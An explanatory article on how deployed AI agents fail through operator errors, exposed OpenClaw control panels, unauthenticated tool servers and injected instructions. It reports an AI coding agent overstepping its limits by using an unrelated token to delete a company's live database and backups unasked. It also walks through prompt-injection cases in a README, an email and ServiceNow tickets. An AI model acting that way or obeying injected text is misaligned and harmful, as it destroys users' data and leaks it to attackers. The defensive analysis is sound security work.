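# How AI agents go wrong after deployment: operator errors, injected instructions and the misuse of tools

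## What an agent is, and what changes when strangers can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act over many steps. With the right tools, an agent asked to arrange a meeting can put it in the calendar, while a plain chatbot can only give advice. During 2025 and 2026, companies and individuals gave agents access to email accounts, files, browsers and command lines, and security researchers began to document how this goes wrong. Many of these failures can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model's goals. The operator (the person or organisation that sets up the agent, grants its permissions and answers for it) leaves access to the agent unsecured or gives it too many permissions. Text from a stranger then reaches the model, which treats it as an instruction and uses the agent's tools to carry it out.

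The word "agent" has no settled definition. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. That covers both a single assistant and layers of agents that hand work to one another, and the underlying mechanism is much the same in both.

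### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request, such as one to run a command and report the output. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

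All of this text has to fit in the context window. Bolin uses the term for the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) that one call to the model can take. People also use it for the text itself, meaning everything the model reads before its next step. The only information the model has is this text and what it learned in training.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and ordinary code runs the operation. The operator can restrict that code as they would any other software. But the model never receives the code behind a tool. It gets a description and, later, a result, and it can't check either against what the tool really did.

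The Codex harness labels each item of text with a role, and system and developer instructions carry more weight than the user's. The model has learned to respect these labels, but they aren't enforced the way file permissions are, and text from a web page sits in the same context window as text from the owner.

### One email, one meeting

In a harmless case, a manager has connected Claude to her Gmail and Google Calendar. A supplier emails her to propose a half-hour call on Monday at ten, and she asks Claude to find the email and book the call.

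1. The harness puts her request into the context window, next to descriptions of the mail and calendar tools.
2. The model emits a call to the mail search tool. Software runs the search in Gmail and returns the supplier's message, which joins the context.
3. The model emits a second call, this time to create an event. In Anthropic's *Tutorial* on building a calendar agent, the tool for this step requires a title, a start and an end, and accepts a list of attendees.
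4. The application asks the manager to approve. She does, and the software creates the event and returns an identifier and the status "created".
5. The model reads that result and tells her that the call is in the calendar.

The agent read her request, the tool descriptions, the supplier's email and the calendar's response. She wrote only the request. The email came from someone outside her company, who could have put anything in it.

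The agent could do far more than the task required. The actions listed in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* include searching and reading mail, sending, replying and forwarding, and creating, changing and deleting events. The task needed one message and one new event. Security engineers' remedy for this gap is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. The approval step in this product partly serves the same purpose, since Claude asks by default before it acts. On business plans, however, the account's owners decide whether members may let some actions run without asking.

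The agent used the manager's own credentials. The connector mirrors her existing Google permissions, so the agent can reach exactly what she can. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's shared channels, instead connects with a credential that belongs to no individual. Anthropic advises administrators to create a dedicated Google account for it, because anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever that account can access. A dedicated account has access to nothing until somebody shares a folder or calendar with it. If an administrator signed in with a personal account instead, anyone in the channel could ask Claude to read that person's private inbox.

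So it matters who is asking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports an experiment from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and trying to break them. The paper defines an agent's owner as the person who configures it and can change or revoke its permissions. The owner of a personal assistant is also its operator. In a company, the organisation is the operator and its staff are users, whom the operator permits to give the agent tasks. An outsider is anyone with no authority over the agent, like the supplier in the example. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a displayed identity is not proof of authority. A message under the owner's name may have come from anyone, and it is hard to build software that accounts for this.

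### Where tools and instructions come from

An operator can write every tool by hand or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard agents use to find and call tools that other programs offer. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The host is the application the person uses. It holds the full conversation, allows or refuses connections, and handles consent. It runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server, or tool server, is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, which limits the information a malicious server can get directly.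 The design does much less to limit what such a server can write, because its tool descriptions and results go into the context window along with everything else.

A tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose in a line or two, and the arguments it takes. The server's author writes the description, and the model reads it to choose which tools to use. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. Servers can also attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the host must not rely on hints from servers it has no reason to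 trust.

Bolin's account of Codex shows that an otherwise careful product can have limited control over its tool servers. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach, but it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, and a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

Agents also take instructions from files. A skill is an installable package that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents load when they need them, and the company made the format an open standard in December 2025. Unlike a tool server, which gives the agent tools to call, a skill gives it text to follow and often code to run. Memory files are notes that the agent saves in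 one session and reads in later ones. They make long projects possible, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may keep acting on a false or planted statement in its memory long after the original source has gone.

Many of the cases that researchers documented in 2026 involve OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and it was later called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its central program, the gateway, connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord, and to memory, tools and a scheduler. According to Shapira and colleagues, the gateway loads text files containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions and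 a profile of its user into the context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of these files. By default the gateway also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so it can act while nobody is typing. An instance on a personal computer can by default access all the files, credentials and services there. The developers intend OpenClaw for one operator, or a team whose members trust each other, because, according to its *Security trust model*, everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the authority that its owner delegated to it.

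### Two ways of being on an open network

When people say that an agent is "exposed to the internet", they can mean two different things. One is that outsiders can connect to the agent's interfaces, such as a control panel with a public address, a tool server that answers any caller, or a chat channel that strangers can join. Internet-wide scans find many such interfaces. The other is that outsiders can write text that the agent will read. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes this distinction in its list of adversaries. An external attacker interacts with the agent through public channels, much as a normal user would. A malicious content provider controls a web page, document or data feed that the agent may read, and never needs to contact the agent.

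Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant with web access and a command line. Its user asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to a project's README file with instructions for any AI that reads it to download and run a program. When the assistant fetches the project, the line enters the model's context, and the model may issue the command. The attacker doesn't have to break into the user's system, because the assistant retrieves the text itself.

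Closing one exposure therefore doesn't close the other. A laptop behind a firewall may accept no outside connections and still run an agent that reads fifty web pages an hour. A password on the control panel doesn't protect the agent from what those pages contain. Conversely, an agent that reads only its owner's files can still have a control panel that anyone can open. An intruder there doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the settings are on the screen.

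Email can belong to either category, depending on the set-up. For the manager's assistant, the inbox is a set of documents to search. The agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues had their own email accounts and replied to routine messages by themselves, so any stranger could start a conversation with them.

### Why a well-tested model can still be unsafe

Tests before release measure something about a model, but how much harm a bad step can do depends on the permissions, the connected tools and the incoming text. The deployment determines all three. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string of text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The model is the same in both cases and may make the same mistake.

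It is also not enough to test each tool separately. The MCP maintainers observe that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent has. If the agent also has a tool that sends data to outside addresses, the two together can leak a mailbox, even if each passed its own review. Since users routinely combine tools from several servers, the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session. No model developer can test every such session in advance, and a server may change its tools the day after an operator tests one.

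The experiment by Shapira and colleagues comes closest to demonstrating this directly. They chose two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, for their performance on coding and general agent tasks, and still counted at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, some with administrator rights, and they shared chat servers with people who were trying to break them, against OpenClaw's recommendations. The researchers set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. An ordinary, cautious installation might do much better, but that rather supports the point, because the improvement would come from how the agent was set up.

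The model also matters, since one that reliably ignored strangers' orders would be safer even in a sloppy deployment, and developers train for this. Dehghantanha nevertheless advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a planning rule, not a measured rate, and it seems right for an operator who can change the permissions the same day but cannot retrain the model. A model that ignored every stranger's orders could still go wrong when following its owner's. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop.

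### Three links in a chain

The manager's assistant shows how these failures can combine. Suppose her company lets it send mail without asking for approval. This is a misconfiguration, meaning a setting, default or permission that gives the agent or an outsider more access than the task needs. An unknown sender then emails her hidden instructions for the assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them. If the model treats these as orders, that is an instruction injection, usually called prompt injection. It is indirect because the instructions arrived in content the agent was reading for its work. The model then issues calls to the search and forwarding tools, and the software executes them with the manager's credentials. The result is exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place where an attacker can read it.

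This particular theft fails if any one of its conditions is missing. If approval is switched on, the forwarding waits for a human, who will stop it if she reads what she is approving. If the model ignores the hidden text, the broad permission goes unused. And if the assistant has no tool for sending mail or otherwise reaching the outside world, it can't send the messages out even if it tries to follow the hidden instructions.

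Each link can also do harm alone. An intruder can take the owner's stored conversations and keys through an open control panel without injecting any text. An injected instruction can make an assistant that has no tools for acting give its user a false summary of a contract. And an agent with tools can delete the wrong files, with no attacker involved, when it misreads an honest request to tidy up some old ones.

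## Control panels and tool servers left open to the internet

In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. The control panel is the web page where an owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case under 25 January. The researcher read the keys to connected applications in the agent's configuration file, then used the chat window to get the agent to use its skills. This gave the researcher root access (full administrator rights) inside the container, the isolated package in which the agent ran. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the catalogue entry, names the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly. It classes the case as an exercise, so the case shows that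 such an intrusion was possible but isn't evidence that criminals had carried one out.

### How a private panel becomes public

Every computer has a network address, 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same machine can reach, known as localhost or loopback. The machine's other addresses can be reached from the home or office network or, on a rented cloud server, from the whole internet. If OpenClaw's gateway listens only on localhost, other machines can't connect to it directly. If it listens on every address, written as 0.0.0.0 in configuration files, anyone who can reach the machine can load the control panel unless a firewall blocks them. This often does little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but on a cloud server it can expose the panel to the internet.

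*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, traces how ordinary users leave their control panels open to the internet. People want to reach their assistant from anywhere, and a private network such as Tailscale takes extra work, so they rent a cheap server and choose "LAN" during setup, which makes the gateway listen on every address. Their first visit from outside ends in an error, because the panel accepts only encrypted connections or connections from localhost. The error message includes the name of a setting that gets round the problem. Turning it on disables device pairing, the step in which the owner approves each new browser, and leaves a password or token as the only barrier. OpenClaw had no rule about how strong that had to be, and in Cruz's test it accepted the single letter "a".

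Other owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that takes connections from the internet and passes them to a service on the same machine. The gateway can then keep listening only on localhost, but every request now reaches it from the proxy's address, 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw automatically trusted local connections, so it could treat a visitor from anywhere as the owner. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, by orlyjamie and Steinberger, says that the gateway had treated all such outside connections as local, potentially skipping authentication and automatically approving new devices.

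Their fix uses the headers that proxies commonly add to record where a request came from. If a request carries such a header and the operator has not listed the proxy as trusted, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local. If the operator has also set no password, the gateway refuses the connection. Requests through a proxy that adds no such header would still pass this check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), a February advisory, describes the same mistake in another part of the program, which receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. That component accepted any request from localhost without checking the password, so when it was behind a proxy, a stranger could send the agent messages.

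### What a stranger gets

An intruder who gets into the panel can reach everything the owner has connected. In Krebs on Security (2026), O'Reilly explains that the intruder can read every key and token the agent uses, and can pull months of private messages and attachments from all the linked chat services. The intruder can also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. Because owners get some of their information through the agent, the intruder can hide messages or change replies before the owner sees them. An owner who relies on the agent to report anything odd may therefore get no warning.

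Keeping a key out of the configuration file may not keep it from an intruder. On a private installation, Cruz asked the agent for its configuration file, which didn't contain the key to the Anthropic account. Cruz then asked for the key itself. The agent ran a series of commands, searched configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs), and printed the key. An intruder in the chat window could have made the same two requests. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* notes that the scheduler and regular prompts that let OpenClaw act unattended also let an intruder keep access after the first visit.

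Attackers were looking for these panels. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, set up a decoy gateway on OpenClaw's usual port, 18789, and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with text. In a passage that Cruz quotes, Fogel and Cohen report that the more sophisticated visitors ignored the model, connected straight to the gateway's programming interface and tried to bypass authentication or run commands.

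### Careless owners or careless defaults?

SecurityScorecard put much of the blame on the product, saying that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 by default and that this led to the large number of exposed panels. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the gateway listens locally by default and that the project advises people who need remote access to use an encrypted tunnel.

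The project's own documentation supports Censys on this point. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), preserved in a third-party copy of the code repository from 25 January, lists loopback as the default and tells operators never to expose an unauthenticated gateway on 0.0.0.0. Two days later, OpenClaw (2026) added a warning to its security policy that the web interface is for local use only and isn't hardened for public exposure.

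The two accounts might be reconciled if SecurityScorecard generalised from container installations. According to *Network exposure* in OpenClaw's current documentation, a gateway inside a container listens on every address if the operator leaves the setting out, because otherwise traffic from outside the container could not reach it. Containers may have behaved the same way in January, but the January page includes no such exception. Even in a container, the operator still has to open a route from the internet.

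The defaults for authentication were worse. Fogel and Cohen write that OpenClaw had authentication disabled by default until late January. The documentation of 25 January describes a slightly safer default. The setup program by then generated a token automatically, but the gateway enforced authentication only if a token or password existed, and an owner who skipped the setup program had neither. OpenClaw's *Web (Gateway)*, from the same period, required authentication whenever the gateway listened beyond localhost. This rule didn't cover a gateway behind a proxy, because that gateway listened on localhost. An owner could therefore keep the recommended listening address, add a proxy for convenience, and end up with a panel that required no authentication.

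Both sides are partly right. Owners generally had to take some step to put the panel on the internet, and the project told them not to. But the program trusted connections from localhost, which could let in anyone who reached the panel, and someone installing a weekend project from a video tutorial could hardly have foreseen that. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without authentication, but Cruz found that installations under the previous name, Moltbot, kept increasing afterwards, for reasons that remained unclear. The current version refuses connections without valid authentication and won't start with a blank password or one copied from the published examples. A short password still only triggers a warning in the security audit.

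Other products were exposed by their default settings alone. Microsoft's security researchers report that the official installation package of Mage AI, an open-source platform for data and AI pipelines, put its web interface on the internet with no login. The package was for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Visitors could run commands with rights that amounted to control of the whole cluster, and attackers did. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default. The agent frameworks kagent and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio are not public by default, but neither requires a login, so a single change to the network settings leaves them open.

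### Why the scans disagree

Three companies published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations within about two weeks, and SecurityScorecard's count then kept rising. SecurityScorecard first released its count on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and its highest figure that month was 135,000, according to longform.social.

| Scan | Date (2026) | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
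| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations on port 18789, added up over daily scans | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Released 9 February | Matches for the panel's browser icon | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, as cited by longform.social | February | Exposed instances, after further scanning | 135,000 |

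The difference is partly due to timing. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so even identical scans a few days apart would have produced different counts. Censys also searched only for the product's two older names, a day after the project had adopted a third.

Bitsight's total is cumulative, so it counts an OpenClaw installation deleted after an afternoon the same as one left running, and there may never have been 30,000 online at once. But Bitsight looked only at the default port, so it would have missed panels that their owners had moved to another port or put behind a proxy on an ordinary web port.

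SecurityScorecard's method accounts for much of its higher figure. When its researchers searched by page title, roughly as Censys had done, they found 24,034 instances. Searching for the icon raised this to 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel, a number close to Censys's result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 instances sat on 28,663 internet addresses, so the number of instances is not the number of machines.

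The jump to 135,000 is harder to explain. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, attributes the growth to adoption. He says scans for a vulnerability usually find the largest number of affected systems on the first day and fewer as people install updates, but here new users kept arriving. That is plausible, but without a breakdown like the one for the first 40,214, we can't tell how many of the additions were working panels.

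Later figures are also hard to compare. According to longform.social, Censys confirmed 63,070 live instances on 31 March, which the article treats as a fall of about 53% from February. But the February count came from a different company, so the change in method may explain some or all of the fall. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search at the RSAC 2026 conference and got almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. Totals from Censys data can evidently differ several times over depending on the search. The lower count seems safer to use because it is based on fingerprinting, which checks what the software is.

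Bad data circulated alongside these counts. Cruz found that a widely shared world map presented as showing OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

All of these scans show that a panel answered a request from a stranger's computer, but not that the stranger could get in. Censys found that most of the panels it could load still asked for a token. The only breakdown of O'Reilly's January search comes second-hand from HackingPassion, which reports over 1,800 panels, while MITRE reports hundreds. According to HackingPassion, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. If that is roughly right, many times more panels were visible than were fully open. The others weren't necessarily safe, since the token might be only one letter long.

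SecurityScorecard initially flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on the owner's machine. It lists three serious flaws, all of which the developers had fixed by 29 January. An attacker can exploit the best known, CVE-2026-25253, only if the owner clicks a malicious link, but the attack works even against a gateway that listens only on localhost. Finding an exposed panel with this flaw therefore doesn't automatically give an attacker access, and a laptop that no scan can see may be just as much at risk. The scans suggest that many owners were slow to update, since 78% of the active panels still carried one of the old names.

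Scans also miss private routes. Many operators reportedly reach their agents through tunnels run by the network company Cloudflare, but Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many. An agent can also reveal details of a private set-up. *Agents Unleashed* describes Moltbook, a discussion site for OpenClaw agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. Within days, users had their agents open more than a million accounts there. Cruz quotes a Moltbook post from an agent's account about gaining control of its owner's phone. No internet scan would have found the phone, because it was connected through Tailscale, the kind of private network that Cruz recommends, but the post gave the owner's first name and the phone's model.

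### Tool servers that answer anyone

A tool server on the internet can be exposed even if the agents that use it are not, because a stranger can use any program that follows MCP to list the server's tools and call them. The first version of MCP, from November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers because developers mostly ran tool servers on their own machines. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth, a standard that lets people log in to a service and give a program access to their account without sharing their password. Servers that authenticate users over the web are supposed to use OAuth, but the protocol doesn't require servers to authenticate anyone.

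Zhou, Zhang and colleagues published the largest of three 2026 measurements, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, in May. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each the opening message of an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that responded as an MCP server should. A manual check of 100 of these found one false positive. Of all 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

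Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and tested how servers behaved. Over four runs in July, Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including certificate records, code repositories and directories of tool servers, and confirmed 640 servers. Padilla then audited 414 of them using software that called their tools with harmless test inputs, which led to 68 vulnerability reports. One server passed search terms unchecked into its database query, so a visitor could rewrite the query. Another fetched any web address it was given, apparently including the internal address where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. Padilla inferred this from a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with the normal 0.3, and did not retrieve any credentials.

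In Padilla's study, 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or a key, so this figure doesn't support Padilla's description of these servers, at one point, as unauthenticated. In the figures from Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth but only about 41% lacked any protection, and the difference is the servers with fixed tokens or keys. Padilla's data show a similar gap. In the third run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let a caller use tools without any credential. This was the only run for which such servers were counted separately.

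The way Padilla selected servers also raises the 91.8% figure. The audit included only servers that completed the opening exchange with an unknown caller. Servers that demanded authentication stayed on the list of candidates, but Padilla did not test them. The figure therefore describes servers that respond to unknown callers without demanding authentication, and is weak evidence about MCP servers in general.

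A token or an OAuth login can also be weak protection. Padilla found servers whose tokens were predictable or empty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many of these flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers had started with 2,428 servers and excluded those they couldn't reach or test automatically, among others, so their result can't be read as a rate for all servers with OAuth.

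The share of servers without authentication is a poor measure of harm. Some servers don't need a login; a tool that searches public documentation, for example, can reasonably be open to anyone. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

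Microsoft's figure is more relevant to operators. Based on signals from its cloud security product, it reports that 15% of remote MCP servers are "severely insecure" and let unauthenticated callers reach sensitive internal data and operations. It saw open servers that gave access to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. Microsoft says this happens because the servers carry out each request with their own permissions instead of the caller's, so a stranger gets whatever access the server has. Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers or its test for "severely insecure", so nobody outside the company can check the figure. The 15% could be consistent with the 41% from Zhou and colleagues if many open servers hold nothing of value.

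Servers that offer a command line are the most dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names and descriptions advertised the ability to run commands. One server can offer several such tools. Padilla did not try to take control of the underlying machines, so the number of servers an intruder could take over is unknown.

Many exposed servers don't last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. This makes it hard to warn their owners, but it also leaves attackers less time to find them. The servers that Padilla had rated critical lasted longer, with only nine of the 41 disappearing.

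## Too much permission, loose credentials and unsafe defaults

In late April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was doing a routine job for the company, with no outsider involved, and it had access that the job didn't need. Operators can make this kind of error even when every port is closed. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had warned in Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realised, and much the same thing happened at PocketOS with a different product.

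### A token for web domains that could delete a database

The agent was working in staging, a test copy that developers keep apart from the live system. According to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), an account from the security company Secure.com, it ran into a credential mismatch and looked for a fix without being asked. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, which works like a password for programs. PocketOS had the token for adding and removing web domains at Railway, its cloud provider, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent sent Railway one request to delete a storage volume, which erased the live data and its backups. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the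 OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* puts more of the blame on PocketOS, for letting the agent work with access to live infrastructure. But PocketOS may not have known the agent had that access, since the company hadn't realised what the token allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. Staging was separate from the live system only as long as the agent didn't find a key to it. If Railway had limited the token to domains, the request would have failed whatever the model did. PocketOS could also have reduced the damage by keeping a recent copy of its data somewhere else.

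We know less about why the model did it. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its reply, which listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted to guessing. The Verge advises caution about the parts of the story that come from the chatbot. That seems right, since a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its action. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while the fuller accounts describe an agent that met an obstacle and improvised. Neither reading changes the facts about the token, the deletion and the outage. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

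AI laboratories can also fail to isolate their test environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the environment connected to the internet.

### Keys within the agent's reach

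The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) uses the term ambient authority for the credentials, network access and system rights that an agent inherits from the environment it runs in. Goel distinguishes this from a capability–intent mismatch, where the operator deliberately grants a tool that can do more than the job requires. For instance, a coding agent may need a command line to run tests. If the operator has stored a key for another program in an environment variable, every command the agent runs can also read that key.

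Goel tested this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and running a pipeline of scripts. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In four runs of one scenario, the agent used the shell for a job that needed only the file tools. In every run of another, it accessed secrets in environment variables, and in every run of a third, a pipeline script sent secrets out. The fourth scenario tested injected instructions. Ten runs of a scenario designed to show a problem can't establish how often it occurs in real deployments. Goel also defines unsafe behaviour broadly, as any action beyond the intended scope of the task, whether or not it does harm. But the shell result still suggests that an agent may use a more powerful tool than it needs simply because the tool is available.

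Some developers write keys into the files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. The agent may well need the keys for its work, but anyone who can read the repository can use them too. Radware's *The New .env*, named after the file where programmers usually keep secrets, looked for leaked credentials in nine types of agent instruction file in code repositories. Google keys were the most common find, because the file that leaked most often was the one for Google's Gemini. Radware also found passwords for production databases, keys for the payment company Stripe and tokens that control Telegram bots. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a developer who checked only the README and setup guide before sharing the code would have missed it.

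OpenClaw saves transcripts of its sessions on the owner's disk, and its documentation warns that any program or user with access to the files can read them. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, changed how OpenClaw handles credentials. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), the guided setup now scans the machine for AI accounts the owner already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in or an API key, and tests the chosen one before saving it. This saves the owner from pasting in keys, but the assistant may then run on an account the owner set up for something else.

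TechSpot reports that the same release masks requests for credentials, so that secrets stay out of the chat history and the model's context, and that it can keep them in the password manager 1Password. Both are improvements, but masking alone wouldn't stop an agent with unrestricted command-line access from searching the disk for a key, as the agent in Cruz's test did.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

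An agent that serves many people on shared credentials, as Claude Tag does, can fetch things for a user who has no access to them. Goel describes this as a way for users to exceed their own permissions without exploiting any software flaw. An intruder who takes over one junior account also gets the agent's access. Microsoft found the same fault in tool servers that carried out strangers' requests with the servers' own permissions.

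By default, OpenClaw puts all of an agent's conversations into one session, so people who share the agent can see each other's history, files and keys, according to the United Nations University (UNU). The project recommends a setting that gives each person a separate session, but warns that this only helps privacy, since the users still share the agent's tools. Version 2.0 added shared sessions in which an owner decides who may read, suggest changes or take part. The developers do not present these controls as a security boundary either, according to Help Net Security.

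An obvious remedy is for the agent to use the permissions of whoever is asking. Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's software for help desks and other company work, does this by default. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the cloud-security company AppOmni, showed that an attacker could bypass this restriction.

When a Now Assist agent can't finish a task alone, software in the background looks for another agent that can. Three defaults made this possible: the available language models supported it, agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others. Customers often didn't realise that their agents had formed a team.

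Costello deployed several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One summarised and categorised help-desk tickets, and another could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this alone. When the administrator ran the categorising agent on the ticket, it called on the agent that could update records, and the restricted text appeared where the ordinary user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send information out by email.

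The agents acted with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the conversation, but the instruction came from someone with far fewer permissions. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions stops the user from exceeding them through the agent, but it doesn't help when the user has broad permissions and someone else wrote the instruction.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. It revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, but it left the feature on by default. The company has a reasonable case, because much of the product's value comes from specialised agents working together, and customers control all the settings involved. Costello agrees that the behaviour isn't a bug in the AI, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it follows from the default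 configuration. The attack also works only if the agents' tools run without supervision. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* lists the supervised mode, "copilot", as the default for workflows in which several agents work as a team. If the ready-made agents in the test were also supervised by default, a customer would have had to turn supervision off before the attack could succeed.

Costello wants the feature to be off until a customer turns it on. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it gains from customers' alarm, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. Costello's proposal seems to me the right design, since an administrator can't make a sensible decision about a team they don't know exists. Customers who want the feature would also lose very little by having to turn it on. Customers would lose more under his fuller remedy, human approval of what the agents do, which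 he concedes would undercut the automation they are paying for.

### Commands without approval or a sandbox

OpenClaw's defaults are looser. Unless the owner changes the settings, the agent runs commands directly on the machine that hosts the gateway, without a sandbox or the owner's approval. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states both defaults, and version 2.0 kept the sandbox off by default. Elsewhere, OpenClaw's documentation calls the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

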